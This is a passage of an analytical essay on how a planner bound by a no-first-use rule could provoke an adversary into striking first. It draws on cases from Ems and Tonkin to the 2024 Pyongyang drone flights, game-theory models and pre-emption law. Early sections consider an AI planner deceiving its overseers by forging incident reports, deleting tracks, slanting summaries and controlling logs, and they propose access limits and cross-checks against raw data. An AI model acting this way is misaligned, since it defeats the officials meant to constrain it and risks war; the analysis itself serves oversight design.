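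Few outsiders believed the accounts of Mukden, Gleiwitz or Mainila, but all three invasions went ahead. It is hard to tell from these cases how much a pretext adds, because the attackers had already decided on conquest. The cases do show that a crude fake can be enough. A planner under a no-first-use rule would need to convince only the officials who apply the rule, and only until the fighting had gone too far to stop.

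### What an AI planner would need

An AI planner might not need to stage an explosion if officials decide whether an attack has happened by looking at a digital picture of the battlefield, because one false entry in that picture could be enough. The planner could invent a report of mortar fire, delete the track showing that its own drone crossed the line first, or label an ambiguous flash as incoming fire. It could also write a summary that leaves out every report pointing the other way, which might mislead officials even if every sentence in it were true.

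The telegram about Chinese reinforcements is the nearest historical parallel, because it would have misled the plotters' own commander, not a foreign government. False data can enter a live warning system by accident, as it did in the American false alarm of 1979. A planner trying to deceive its superiors would also have to control the kind of checks that exposed that error, or act before those checks were finished.

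Secrecy would be easier for a machine in one respect, because human plots leak through accomplices and a system that can edit the record itself needs none. It would still leave traces in its logs unless it also controlled them. Satellite data, allied radar data and the adversary's own protests would be harder to falsify. The system's access therefore matters more than its cleverness. It has little opportunity to stage anything if it can read the incident record but not write to it, and if someone compares its summaries with the raw data.

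### What a rule against deception would catch

Officials could forbid a planner to create, alter or pass on misleading information about who attacked whom. This rule would have covered the Mukden explosion, the Gleiwitz broadcast and the Soviet claim about Mainila. It is also easier to write than a rule against causing an attack, because it depends on facts, such as whether a Finnish gun fired on Mainila, rather than on forecasts.

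The valley planner would easily comply with it, since its plan works just as well without secrecy. When the sentry shoots, the report that he fired first is true. Some provocations are secret, such as the drone flights over Pyongyang in October 2024, but they don't have to be. The Kwantung Army held its night exercises within earshot of 10,000 Chinese soldiers. If one of them had fired back on 16 September, Itagaki would have had a real attack to report and wouldn't have needed to damage the railway.

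## Deployments, messages and incursions meant to draw fire

After a successful provocation, it is easier to establish who attacked than whether the planner wanted the attack, because the move itself seldom reveals the planner's intent. Evidence of intent tends to come from diaries, memoirs and private notes, and historians have argued over some of these for decades.

### Bismarck's telegram, 1870

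In 1870 Otto von Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, wanted to unite Germany and, according to Maddox, decided a French attack would help. He had backed a Prussian prince for the Spanish throne, which alarmed France. The prince withdrew, but the French government demanded a promise that Prussia would never try this again.

Bismarck next doctored a telegram, which Maddox wrongly describes as a letter from the Prussian king to Napoleon III. An official travelling with the king had sent it to Bismarck from the spa town of Ems on 13 July. It reported that the king had refused the promise, and that he had later declined to see the French ambassador again because he now had confirmation of the prince's withdrawal and nothing more to discuss. Bismarck cut this explanation and released the shortened telegram to the press, making it seem that the king had abruptly dismissed the ambassador. France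 declared war six days later.

France's declaration of war helped Bismarck keep his allies. The south German states had treaties with Prussia, but they might well have stayed out of a war that Prussia started. They fought alongside Prussia, and the German Empire followed in January 1871.

The best evidence of purpose is Bismarck's memoirs, which are unusually explicit. He recalled telling the army's leaders over dinner that the shortened text would act on the French like a red rag on a bull, and that Prussia had to be the side under attack. But he wrote this some twenty years later, when he had good reason to take credit for the war that unified Germany. The French government had also escalated the dispute by demanding the promise, so it is hard to know how much difference the editing made.

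A rule against misleading information about who attacked whom would not have covered Bismarck's edited Ems telegram, because it reported a conversation rather than an attack. A broader ban on misleading anyone might have covered it, although Bismarck misled mostly by leaving things out.

### Polk's troops on the Rio Grande, 1846

President James K. Polk used a deployment early in 1846, when he ordered General Zachary Taylor to march from Corpus Christi to the Rio Grande. Texas had just joined the United States, and the United States and Mexico both claimed the land between the Nueces River and the Rio Grande. Taylor's men built a fort facing the Mexican town of Matamoros. On 25 April Mexican cavalry attacked an American patrol on the north bank of the Rio Grande and killed about a dozen soldiers.

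Polk told Congress that the attack was unprovoked. As Gurantz points out, he left out that American troops had moved into disputed territory. Polk also claimed to have made every effort at reconciliation, although talks had collapsed over American demands for Mexican land, and he presented one isolated attack as a Mexican proclamation of war. Congress had serious doubts but authorised the war because of the emergency. The skirmish was thus used to justify a much larger response, which ended with the United States holding California and New Mexico.

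Maddox states flatly that Taylor marched to draw an attack. Ulysses S. Grant, who was there as a young lieutenant, thought so too. He wrote in his memoirs that the army was "sent to provoke a fight" and that it was essential for Mexico to begin it. But Grant was a junior officer judging his superiors' motives, and he was writing forty years later.

According to Polk's diary, he and his cabinet agreed on 9 May to ask Congress for war over unpaid claims and Mexico's refusal to receive his envoy. News of the fighting arrived only that evening. So Polk wanted a war but apparently didn't think he needed an attack to ask for one, though the attack made it much harder for Congress to refuse. The march also had an ordinary purpose, since a government that claims a river as its border has some reason to put troops there.

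Such moves can succeed even when nobody shoots. In 1812 General George Mathews, an agent of President James Madison, led a small rebel army and some gunboats from Georgia against the Spanish fort at Fernandina in East Florida. According to Maddox, neither side would fire first, and Mathews couldn't without ruining his claim to be defending the place. The nine Spanish soldiers in the fort eventually surrendered. Mathews gained a town this way, whereas a provocation that drew no fire gained the planner nothing in the valley figures. Madison's government soon disavowed Mathews because of bad press and foreign pressure, but it also quietly reinforced its troops there.

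### Stimson's diary, 1941

In his diary for 25 November 1941, Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, recorded that President Roosevelt had warned at a White House meeting that Japan might attack within days. He wrote that the question was "how we should maneuver them into the position of firing the first shot" without too much danger to the United States.

Some historians, starting with Charles Beard in the 1940s, have read Stimson's sentence as an admission that the administration set out to provoke Japan. Washington had frozen Japanese assets that summer, which cut off most of Japan's oil. The day after the meeting, Secretary of State Cordell Hull handed Japan's envoys a note asking for a full withdrawal from China and Indochina, and the Japanese government treated it as an ultimatum. On this reading, the attack on Pearl Harbor on 7 December was the first shot Stimson had wanted, though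 far more damaging than he had in mind. Congress then declared war almost unanimously.

In 1953, Richard Current argued instead that Stimson and the others expected Japan to attack British, Dutch or Thai territory and leave American territory alone. In his reading, they worried that Congress might not regard such an attack as a reason for war. "Maneuvering" Japan would then mean declaring beforehand that a Japanese advance past a certain line threatened the United States, so that crossing the line would count as the first shot. Stimson himself gave a simpler explanation in 1946, when he told a congressional inquiry that the administration had thought it desirable to let Japan strike first so that nobody could doubt who the aggressor was.

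Letting an enemy strike first is very different from provoking it to strike. Israel let its enemies strike first in 1973, which is close to what a no-first-use rule requires. The War Department's order to its Pacific commanders on 27 November 1941 fits the milder reading of the diary entry, that the United States meant only to let Japan strike first. If war was unavoidable, the United States wanted Japan to commit the first overt act, but commanders were not to let this endanger their defence. The Japanese carriers had already sailed for Hawaii when Hull delivered his note, which counts against the idea that the note caused the attack, although Tokyo could still have recalled them. The milder reading seems better, but a planner who wanted to provoke Japan could have written the same diary entry.

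### The Gulf of Tonkin, 1964

In the summer of 1964, South Vietnamese crews raided the North Vietnamese coast in fast boats under a covert American programme called 34A, while US destroyers sailed nearby to intercept radio and radar signals. The destroyers patrolled in waters that the United States considered international, and the US government did not acknowledge its part in the raids.

On the night of 30 July the raiders shelled two islands. On 2 August three North Vietnamese torpedo boats attacked the destroyer USS Maddox in the same area. The destroyer fired first as the boats approached. The boats then launched torpedoes, which missed, but one bullet hit the ship. President Johnson did not retaliate, but he sent the Maddox back with a second destroyer. The raiders struck the coast again on the night of 3 August.

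The next night the two destroyers reported another attack. Within hours the patrol's commander cabled that freak weather effects and over-eager sonar operators might account for many of the reports. Johnson ordered air strikes, and on 7 August Congress authorised him to take all necessary measures, with only two senators voting against. Robert Hanyok, a historian at the US National Security Agency, later concluded from the intercepted signals that no attack had taken place that night.

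Although the real attack brought no retaliation, a later report of an attack that never happened led to bombing and a legal basis for the war. The real attack probably made the later report believable. Once a planner has drawn fire, officials may check the next report less carefully.

The evidence is mixed on whether the destroyer's patrol was meant to provoke an attack. George Ball, who was under secretary of state at the time, told the BBC in 1977 that the patrol was mainly for provocation. The historian Edwin Moïse, who wrote a book on the incidents, concluded that the administration had not set out to create them. In a memorandum to Johnson on 8 September 1964, William Bundy, an assistant secretary of state, discussed whether to provoke North Vietnam deliberately, for example by sailing patrols closer to the coast and linking them with the 34A raids. He advised against this for the time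 being. The memorandum is stronger evidence than Ball's or Moïse's later judgment. It shows that officials understood by September that raids and patrols together could draw an attack, but it does not prove that anyone had planned this in July.

### Drones over Pyongyang, 2024

Two South Korean courts have examined a more recent attempt to get around a different rule, which allows the president to declare martial law only in wartime or a comparable national emergency. According to both courts, President Yoon Suk Yeol sent drones over Pyongyang in October and November 2024 to provoke North Korea into creating such an emergency. An attack would have given him an argument for using soldiers against his opponents at home. The problem is similar to the valley planner's because Yoon could influence the enemy behaviour that would allow him to use the power he wanted.

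Yoon's party had no majority in parliament, and he had struggled to pass laws. The trial court found, according to the Seoul newspaper The Dong-A Ilbo, that he met several generals and officials at a secure government house in March 2024 and talked about emergency powers. One of them, Kim Yong-hyun, became defence minister later that year and began detailed preparations for martial law in September.

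Soldiers launched the first two drones on 3 October from an island near the sea border. According to The Korea Herald's *Ex-intel chief's role meets treason criteria in Yoon martial law plot*, a military disciplinary committee counted 18 drones flown over Pyongyang and three other cities in 11 operations by 19 November. The drones dropped leaflets meant to humiliate North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un.

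The Drone Operations Command bypassed the normal chain of command when it sought approval for the flights, sending its plan directly to the president's office under the title "Report for V", meaning Yoon. The later orders passed through the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the military's top command, but nobody consulted the National Security Office, the president's own security staff. The organisers also kept the flights secret from South Korea's front-line units, US forces and the United Nations Command, which supervises the armistice. The disciplinary committee pointed out that front-line troops could not have responded promptly if North Korea had attacked.

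#### Yeo In-hyung's notes

The most direct evidence of purpose came from notes on the phone of Yeo In-hyung, who headed the Defence Counterintelligence Command. Seo, Lendon and Valerio quoted several of them in *The phone notes that reveal an alleged plan*, a CNN report on the indictment. On 18 October, Yeo wrote of the need to create an unstable situation or seize one. In another note, he proposed targets that would make North Korea lose so much face that it felt forced to respond, and listed Pyongyang, two nuclear sites and Kim Jong Un's holiday homes. On 23 October, he set "national security crisis" as the minimum goal. On 5 November, he wrote, "Enemy action must come first."

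That last note amounts to a provoker's reading of a rule, in which the condition has to be met and the enemy has to meet it. On 9 November, Yeo listed people to arrest, including the opposition leader, according to Financial News' *Special Prosecutor Team for Insurrection and Treason Files Additional Charges Against Yoon* (2025).

The notes have limits as evidence. Those with published dates were all written after the first flight and after North Korea complained publicly on 11 October, so they bear most directly on the later flights. Yeo also did not order the operation, and the trial court thought he had gone along with it passively. Both courts relied on the notes together with how the flights were run.

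#### The Joint Chiefs' warnings

Officers at the Joint Chiefs warned that the drone flights could provoke North Korea unnecessarily, but Kim Yong-hyun continued them even after North Korea had made them public. He officially justified them as a response to the rubbish-filled balloons that North Korea had been floating across the border. But the flights continued between 24 October and 17 November, when no balloons came. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs, Kim Myung-soo, realised that the balloons were not the reason and refused orders for more flights, according to OhmyNews' *"김정은 체면 손상시켜 국지전 유도"... 국방부, 여인형 '일반이적 혐의' 인정*, a report on the disciplinary decision.

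The defence minister then tried to bypass the chairman. He told the Joint Chiefs' head of operations to skip the chairman when the next balloons arrived and report at once that military action was necessary. He also sounded out the commander of the ground forces about something stronger than drones. The appeal court treated both steps as signs of the flights' purpose, as OhmyNews' *'북한 도발 유도' 징역 23년, 윤석열 웃으며 "고생했다"* reported.

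The trial court believed that the Joint Chiefs' reluctance may have prevented a clash, since the drones would otherwise have flown more often (경향신문's *윤석열 ‘징역 30년’ 중형 선고 이유 보니···“정치적 목적으로 무인기 보내 국민 배반”*). These officers did not know about the plan for martial law, but they became suspicious because the stated reason did not match the timing. A human reviewer could check a machine's proposals for the same kind of mismatch.

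#### Threats without an attack

North Korea responded loudly but did not attack. It published photographs of a drone caught in a tree and accused the South of violating its airspace. Kim Yo Jong, the leader's sister, warned of "severe consequences". Artillery units near the border went on alert, and the North blew up two roads to the South.

Yoon declared martial law anyway, on the night of 3 December 2024. He cited the threat from North Korean communists and "anti-state forces" in the opposition, but had no attack to point to. Members of parliament pushed past soldiers into the chamber and voted the decree down within hours. No one can know whether a real clash would have changed their votes. The appeal court thought Yoon and the others had wanted a clash partly so that the public would accept martial law and the army would obey.

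### The verdict and the appeal

Prosecutors indicted Yoon, Kim Yong-hyun and Yeo in November 2025 for abuse of power and for aiding the enemy, an offence that covers harming South Korea's military interests. They did not bring the perhaps more obvious charge of inducing foreign aggression, which carries the death penalty. That charge requires collusion with the foreign state, which is not needed to provoke an attack, and investigators found none.

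On 12 June 2026 the Seoul Central District Court convicted them and sentenced Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun to 30 years each, five more than prosecutors had sought for Kim, and Yeo to 15. The judges held that Yoon and Kim had tried to manufacture an emergency to use a power that exists for real ones. They did not treat North Korea's restraint as a mitigating factor, because nobody could have counted on it.

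Yoon's lawyers argued that the flights were a legitimate military response to some 7,000 balloons. The balloons were real, and dropping leaflets in return for rubbish is a fairly mild response. But this defence was hard to reconcile with Yoon's claim that he had neither ordered nor approved the flights. The trial judges rejected it mainly because such strong measures were hard to explain as a response to balloons during weeks when there were none. The appeal judges added that the balloon threat had not changed in a way that required a new response.

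The Seoul High Court ruled on the appeal on 4 December 2026. It agreed that the purpose of the flights was to create the conditions for martial law, but it cut the sentences, as Shin and Lee, in *Court cuts Yoon’s sentence to 23 years in case over alleged plot*, reported:

| Defendant | Trial court, June 2026 | Appeal court, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Yoon Suk Yeol, president | 30 years | 23 years |
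| Kim Yong-hyun, defence minister | 30 years | 23 years |
| Yeo In-hyung, counterintelligence commander | 15 years | 10 years |
| Kim Yong-dae, drone commander | 3 years, suspended | 2 years 6 months, suspended |

The appeal court also narrowed the offence of aiding the enemy. A defendant must now have actually harmed the country's military interests, not just put them at risk. The judges feared the offence would otherwise cover too much, according to 세계일보's *윤석열, '북한 무인기 작전' 혐의 2심 징역 23년…7년 감형*. They acquitted the defendants on the part of the charge about danger to soldiers and civilians, but upheld the convictions because the operation had wasted military resources and given away secrets.

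This is an odd basis for punishing a provocation. The flights were wrong mainly because they might have started a war, but under the narrower reading that danger does not count as harm. A cheaper operation that lost no drones might fall outside the offence, though it could still be an abuse of power.

Two other changes favoured the defendants. The court treated aiding the enemy and abuse of power as one act, which limited the sentence to the range for the graver offence. According to 조's Voice of America report, *윤석열 전 한국 대통령, ‘평양 무인기’ 항소심서 징역 23년*, it also counted the absence of a clash in their favour, which the trial court had refused to do. The courts' disagreement matters for any rule against provocation because the defendants did not choose how North Korea would react.

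One of the three appeal judges, Min Seong-cheol, dissented. He accepted that the flights were meant to prepare for martial law, but thought this made them part of the insurrection for which Yoon was already on trial, so the separate charge amounted to prosecuting him twice. The courts held most of the hearings in private to protect military secrets and have not published either judgment, so the public knows the reasoning mainly from what the judges read aloud.

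Lawyers for Yoon and Kim Yong-hyun said on the day of the ruling that they would appeal to the Supreme Court, and Yoon's team repeated that the flights were a legitimate response, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea court reduces Yoon’s jail sentence in North Korea drone case*. As of 5 December, news outlets had not reported that an appeal had been filed.

### Dual-purpose moves

Most of these moves had a real use, defensive or otherwise, but also made an attack more likely. Taylor's march supported a border claim, the destroyers collected signals, and the leaflets could pass as a response to the balloons. Maddox lists troops positioned to respond as one sign of a planned provocation, but concedes that they may look the same as troops positioned for defence. Gurantz adds that leaders can deceive themselves, so even an honest account of their reasons may not show whether they meant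 to provoke an attack.

In the Pyongyang case, people with different purposes carried out the same flights. Prosecutors did not charge the Joint Chiefs' officers who passed on the orders, or charge the drone commander with aiding the enemy, because none of them knew about the plan for martial law. The judges inferred the purpose from evidence around the flights, such as the weeks without balloons, the officials left out and the notes on Yeo's phone. They would not have had this evidence if the minister had ordered flights only on days when balloons came, told the security office and had colleagues who wrote nothing down.

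The valley planner may leave even less evidence of its intent. Its provocation had a downside of 5 and a benefit of 19, which came from raising the chance of a war. Suppose the night patrols also collect information about the opposing post. If that information is worth 6, the patrols are worth ordering even if the sentry is certain never to shoot. If it is worth 4, the planner orders them only because the sentry might shoot. An officer watching the patrol set out can't tell which case applies, because the same soldiers take the same path in both.

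## Why a provoked state attacks, and why it often does not

In the valley figures, provocation raised the probability of attack from 0.02 to 0.40, but those numbers are imaginary, and real adversaries may be much harder to provoke. They have an obvious reason not to attack, because a planner that wants an attack presumably expects to benefit from the war that follows. In *Collusion Among Adversaries*, a set of slides on a formal model of crises, Malis (2025) asks how provoking can be in one side's interest when responding is in the other's. Some answers rely on anger or pride, and others on fear.

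### Outrage

In *On Provocation* (2017), Todd Hall defines provocations as acts that officials see as deliberate and wrongful challenges to their values or goals, and that outrage them into a rash, aggressive response. The outrage can be personal, when leaders are furious, performative, when they act it out, or popular, when the public is angry. Each kind can intensify the others, and people with their own motives can encourage them. Hall's main case is 1870, when France rushed into a war that it lost.

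Hall thinks the pressure to retaliate is strong but temporary. If so, a provoker needs the target to decide quickly, and a government that can delay its response for a week or two may be fairly safe. Hall's definition counts an act as a provocation only if it draws an outraged response, so the theory is better at explaining why a provocation worked than at predicting which acts will work.

### Reputation and honour

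A target may also have sound reasons to fight. *Coercion and Provocation* (Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang, 2019) argues that threats and attacks raise the cost of backing down as well as the expected cost of fighting, though they are usually assumed to make a target more willing to give way. A government that yields under pressure may damage its reputation and so invite further demands, or it may feel that it has lost its honour. If the cost of backing down rises by more than the cost of fighting, the target becomes more willing to fight.

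This is hard to test on historical cases, because countries that suffer provocations are usually in a worsening dispute already, and an attack also reveals how hostile the attacker is. Dafoe and his colleagues therefore ran a survey experiment in February 2016, with their analysis registered in advance. They recruited 1,761 Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and had them read about a dispute between the United States and China over military access to the East China Sea. One group read only this background, while another also read that China had deliberately shot down an American plane and killed the pilot.

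| Respondents willing to | No incident | Plane shot down |
|---|---|---|
| Use force | 40% | 64% |
| Accept at least a low risk of war | 42% | 58% |
| Accept some economic costs | 57% | 66% |
| Accept some military deaths | 27% | 38% |

Respondents also read that the United States had either the stronger or the weaker forces for a conflict in the area. The attack shifted opinion roughly six to ten times as much as this difference in strength did.

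Two more groups read about a Chinese pilot who made several dangerously close passes. In one version the planes narrowly missed each other, and in the other they collided on the third pass and the American pilot died. Since luck decided which happened, readers should have learned little more about China from the collision than from the near miss. Even so, support for using force was 46% after the near miss and 58% after the collision. Willingness to accept economic costs rose too, but the changes in tolerance for deaths and for the risk of war could have been chance. A fifth group read that a pilot had died in a crash during a routine exercise in a storm, and this death had no detectable effect. People seem to become more willing to use force because an opponent caused the harm, not simply because they lost someone.

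The near miss is the most relevant result for a planner under a no-first-use rule, because it involves no shooting or deaths. Support for force was only six points higher in the near-miss group than in the group with no incident. With about 350 people in each group, a gap that size could easily be due to chance. The clear effects came from incidents that killed someone, which are the incidents a no-first-use rule is most likely to forbid. The respondents were also ordinary citizens reacting to an imaginary event, and supporting force in a survey is very different from ordering an attack.

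Dafoe and colleagues judge from their review of past crises that incidents are more provocative when they are public, disrespectful and apparently deliberate, and when nobody apologises. A planner can usually arrange all these conditions without firing.

### Tying the adversary's hands

Cho (2018), in *Tying The Adversary's Hands*, uses a narrower concept, the "provocative effect". This is the rise in a target's willingness to fight that comes from anger or wounded honour, when the thing in dispute is worth no more than before and the military balance hasn't changed. In a survey experiment on the American public, Cho found that anger and concern for honour directly accounted for more than a third of the rise in resolve after a foreign provocation. Concern for honour had the most effect on doves, who would otherwise have opposed escalation. Respondents were also less inclined to punish a president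 for escalating in the first place.

The title reverses a familiar idea in the study of crises, that leaders make threats believable by tying their own hands. In Cho's account, a leader can tie the other side's hands by accident. Two governments that would at first both rather concede than fight can insult each other until neither will concede, and so go to war.

Cho accepts that fear can also cause such a war, if a government believes its opponent wants much more than the thing in dispute. But a government that expects an attack and doesn't think the stake is worth a war should give up the stake instead of striking first. In the valley, that would mean pulling back the post. The planner would hardly count that as a failure, since it would gain ground without fighting.

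### When a costless message is enough

Malis explains how a provocation can work on a calm target. The model has a foreign leader, a home leader who may want a conflict, and a domestic actor whose support the home leader needs. The domestic actor might be the voters, a legislature, or a civilian government with hawkish generals. It prefers peace and will support a war only if it thinks war is coming anyway.

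Each leader knows privately how much he or she wants to fight. The home leader first sends the foreign leader a private message that is either provocative or reassuring. Sending either kind of message has no downside in itself. The foreign leader then decides whether to mobilise, and the domestic actor decides whether to support its own leader. Finally, both leaders decide simultaneously whether to attack.

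Reluctant home leaders send reassurance. The most aggressive ones send a provocative message and will attack whatever happens. Between them are leaders who send the same provocative message but will attack only with domestic support. The foreign leader can't tell a bluffer from a leader who means it. Let q be the chance that the sender of a provocative message would attack regardless. The foreign leader mobilises if

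θ + qλ > κ − δ

where θ is how much the foreign leader values fighting, λ is the cost of suffering an attack without fighting back, κ is the cost of war, and δ is what a leader saves by preparing for it. Suppose war costs 10, preparing saves 4, fighting is worth 2 to the foreign leader, and suffering an attack unprepared costs 12. The foreign leader mobilises if q is above one third.

The domestic actor then supports the war. It knows that its own leader probably caused the mobilisation, but it expects the foreign leader to attack and would rather be ready. Malis calls this collusion because the foreign leader gets to fight prepared and the home leader gets support, which leaves the domestic actor worse off. The officials who apply a no-first-use rule could be in the same position. Even if they know that the planner provoked an attack, they may see little choice but to let the planner respond.

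Malis applies the model to the Ems telegram, the Gulf of Tonkin and the Pyongyang drones, but the fit is loose because sending destroyers or drones takes resources, unlike sending the model's messages. In the model, a leader who can provoke with a message can also reassure with one, and if leaders' appetites for war are evenly spread, peace is more likely with messages than without them.

In the model, the home leader is free to strike first, but a planner under a no-first-use rule is not. If the adversary knows about the rule and fully believes it, q is zero. The condition then reduces to θ > κ − δ, which describes a foreign leader who would have mobilised even after a reassuring message, so the provocation changes nothing. A public and credible rule should therefore make it much harder to provoke an adversary through fear, though not through anger or wounded pride. The valley orders don't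 have this effect unless somebody shows them to the other government. Even then, a government that expects the planner to find some excuse for firing would put q well above zero.

### An extremist with two audiences

In Malis's model, a leader uses a foreign enemy to win over people at home. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström study an extremist who uses one to push a leader into a harder line. Two leaders, A and B, each choose to act as a hawk or a dove. The extremist, who belongs to A's country and knows how reluctant A is to act as a hawk, sends a message that both leaders hear.

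For either leader, the gain from acting as a hawk is

μ − c + (d − μ)p

where c is the leader's own cost of aggression, μ is the advantage of being a hawk against a dove, d is the cost of being a dove against a hawk, and p is the chance that the other leader acts as a hawk. If c is 4, μ is 2 and d is 6, the gain is 4p − 2. This leader stays peaceful until the chance that the other side is hawkish passes one half.

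The extremist provokes only when A is a "weak moderate", who would otherwise stay peaceful but will turn hawkish out of fear, because a hawk needs no encouragement and a committed dove wouldn't respond. B knows this, so it takes a provocation as a sign that A is about to turn hawkish. Unless B is a committed dove, it then turns hawkish too, which gives A a reason to turn hawkish.

Baliga applied this to the ISI, Pakistan's military intelligence service, in *A Strategy for Peace* (Kellogg Insight, 2012). In his account, the ISI antagonised India when Pakistan had a conciliatory leader, so that India's reaction would force that leader to respond. He noted that no terrorist attack preceded Pakistan's 1999 operation at Kargil, in Kashmir, and suggested that the ISI saw no need for one because the army was going to act anyway.

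Even the extremist's silence does some harm in the model, because it rules out a weak moderate and gives B more reason to suspect it faces a hawk. Both leaders, however hawkish, would be better off without the extremist. But they can't easily agree to ignore provocations, because each would urge the other to stay calm whatever it planned to do itself, so the appeal wouldn't reveal its own intentions. A leader who doesn't react may also look weak at home. Baliga and Sjöström cite Jimmy Carter, who lost the 1980 election partly over the hostage crisis in Iran.

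The provoker has to know its own side, A, well. If it misjudges A, it may get its worst result, in which B turns hawkish while A stays peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström find that provoking without this knowledge is more likely to help the provoker when tension is already high and more likely to backfire when it is low. Evdokimov and Garfagnini (2025) tested a laboratory version of the game in *Third-party manipulation of conflict* and found that hawkish messages made hawkish choices more likely. But the senders did not use the messages strategically, so the experiment supports the model's account of the targets better than its account of the provoker.

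### Use-or-lose pressure

Fear is more dangerous when a state thinks it is about to lose its nuclear weapons. Barry Posen, a political scientist at MIT, explained in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991) that conventional bombing of radars, airfields and command posts can also weaken the nuclear forces that depend on them. The state under attack may then have to decide whether to use its nuclear weapons while it still can. One of Posen's examples was a hypothetical NATO campaign in northern waters that sank Soviet submarines carrying nuclear missiles.

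Caitlin Talmadge applied the argument to China in *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2017). She concluded that an American conventional campaign would threaten much but not all of China's nuclear arsenal. She thought the losses would matter less than what Chinese leaders took them to mean. If they believed the United States was trying to disarm them, they might use a few nuclear weapons for military advantage or bargaining leverage, despite their pledge. However, Fiona Cunningham and Taylor Fravel found in 2019 that Chinese strategists were confident that a conventional war with the United States would stay conventional, although that confidence could make them careless. China's arsenal has also grown a good deal since Talmadge wrote, which should ease the pressure to use nuclear weapons first.

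This matters for a nuclear no-first-use rule because the rule doesn't forbid conventional attacks on nuclear forces. A planner could keep its pledge and still give the adversary a strong reason to use nuclear weapons first. It would rarely want to, since the weapons would be used against it. The greater danger is that a planner ranks targets by their conventional military value without considering how attacking them would affect the adversary's nuclear forces.

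### How rarely states strike first out of fear

States seem rarely to start pre-emptive wars, which are wars begun out of fear that the other side is about to attack. According to an essay published by the Carnegie Council, Dan Reiter's 1995 article *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* found only three in a century: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea and the Six-Day War of 1967. The essay's explanation is that governments can rarely tell whether an opponent's preparations are aggressive or defensive. *Preemptive War*, a course page from Game Theory 101, adds that the advantage of striking first is seldom large enough to outweigh the losses a war brings.

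In *The Practice of Pre-emptive and Preventive Wars*, Lindley (2006) estimated that 29% of the 79 major wars between states from 1816 to 1997 were pre-emptive or preventive, with a range of 19% to 33% depending on the coding. He mostly identified these wars by looking for cases where a state content with the status quo attacked one that wasn't. His figure is much higher than Reiter's, but the two are compatible because Lindley's includes preventive wars, which respond to more distant threats, and his databases don't record how close the threat was.

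States have often held back even after an opponent killed their people. In 1904 Russian warships fired on British fishing boats near the Dogger Bank, and in 1937 Japanese aircraft sank the American gunboat Panay. Neither incident led to war at the time. Dafoe and colleagues think it helped that the offender apologised publicly and in a way that required some sacrifice, because this let the injured government save face. A planner trying to start a war can refuse to apologise.

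During the Cuban Missile Crisis in October 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane over Cuba without Moscow's approval, killing its pilot. "They've fired the first shot," John F. Kennedy said. His commanders pressed him to strike back, but he offered the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev a deal, which Khrushchev accepted.

### Predicting the response

The Cuban case shows why Reiter's count is a poor guide to the probability of an attack in the valley. Each of his three wars required a government to decide on war. The planner needs only a shot, which a soldier may fire against his government's wishes. The planner then decides how to respond, and it is unlikely to show Kennedy's restraint. So shots at a border post can be fairly common even if wars that begin with a deliberate pre-emptive attack are very rare.

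Nobody seems to have a good estimate of how often provocative patrols draw fire. Past crises are hard to learn from, because an adversary that escalates out of anger looks much like one that is frightened, greedy or misinformed. Cho also points out that a provocation can make a government willing to fight without anyone noticing, if the other side happens to stop first. The theories also imply different moves. A planner relying on wounded honour would want a public insult, while one relying on fear could send a private threat. Neither theory does much to explain an attack that begins with a tired sentry's mistake.

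However, the planner may not need much accuracy. In the payoff model, ignoring a letter was worthwhile if it raised the attack probability by just 0.02. Nightly patrols also show the planner how the sentries at this particular post react, which no historical study could. It can see whether they shout, call for help or raise their rifles, and adjust the next patrol. It could still misjudge them, as the organisers of the Pyongyang flights misjudged North Korea after weeks of watching it react.

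## Making an attack imminent: the pre-emption exception and third parties

Many rules against striking first make an exception for an attack that is about to happen, since few governments would order their forces to wait while an enemy prepares to fire. A planner that can't get an adversary to attack may still be able to use this exception. The planner or an ally can provoke the adversary into preparing for war, and the planner can then cite those preparations as grounds for firing first.

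In the valley, this would be better for the planner than an ordinary provocation. The planner isn't struck first, so the war is worth close to 100 instead of 80. Suppose its moves again lower its payoff by 5 and have a 0.40 chance of producing preparations that satisfy the exception. The plan is then worth 0.40 × 100 + 0.60 × 30 − 5 = 53, compared with 45 for provoking a real shot. Even a 0.29 chance would make it worth as much as provocation. Preparations are probably also easier to bring about than a shot. North Korea never attacked over the drones, but it put its border artillery on alert.

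The exception also makes the adversary easier to frighten. In Malis's model, a government that fully believes in a no-first-use rule has no reason to fear a first strike. If the rule has an exception for imminent attacks, that government has to worry that its own precautions will provoke a first strike.

### The standard for imminence

The usual standard for pre-emptive self-defence comes from a dispute between the United States and Britain. In December 1837, a British force from Canada crossed the Niagara River and burned the Caroline, an American steamboat that was supplying Canadian rebels. In the correspondence that followed, US Secretary of State Daniel Webster accepted that a state might sometimes use force on another's territory in self-defence, but only if the need was "instant, overwhelming, and leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". According to the encyclopedia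 article *Caroline affair*, the scholar Tom Nichols wrote in 2008 that the test was still an accepted part of international law.

The UN Charter of 1945 bans the use of force between states, but Article 51 preserves self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about whether that leaves room for Webster's exception. Middle East Eye summarises the main positions as set out by Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law:

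| Reading | When a state may use force in self-defence |
|---|---|
| Strict | Only after an armed attack |
| Anticipatory, in the temporal sense | When an attack is about to happen |
| Anticipatory, in the broader causal sense | When the attacker has the intent and the capability, and this is the last chance to stop it |
| Preventive | Against a threat that may develop later (unlawful, in Milanovic's view) |

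Chatham House's *With Iran attacks, President Trump is making the use of force* (2026) gives a narrow version of the anticipatory reading. The other side must have readied its weapons for an immediate attack and decided to launch it. The article rejects a wider right to strike whenever both sides expect war and going first would help, because that would give every state a reason to go first. Its example of a lawful first strike is Israel's attack on Egypt in 1967. That case is doubtful, because Menachem Begin, who was in the Israeli cabinet at the time, said in 1982 that Egypt's troop concentrations did not prove it was about to attack.

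All these readings depend on what the adversary is doing or may do, not on why. A government could therefore meet the narrow test even if it had frightened its neighbour into massing troops on the border. Causes do sometimes matter elsewhere in the law. Chatham House notes that a state would find it hard to justify a humanitarian intervention if it had helped to bring about the emergency. Courts have also had to deal with self-defence by people who provoked their attackers.

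Webster's phrase "no choice of means" can be read to take into account what caused the threat. If the valley planner could remove the threat by calling off its patrols, it has another means and doesn't need to fire. But this reasoning applies only while calling off the patrols would still help. A planner could keep up the pressure until the other side was committed to attacking, and by then the planner would have no other means.

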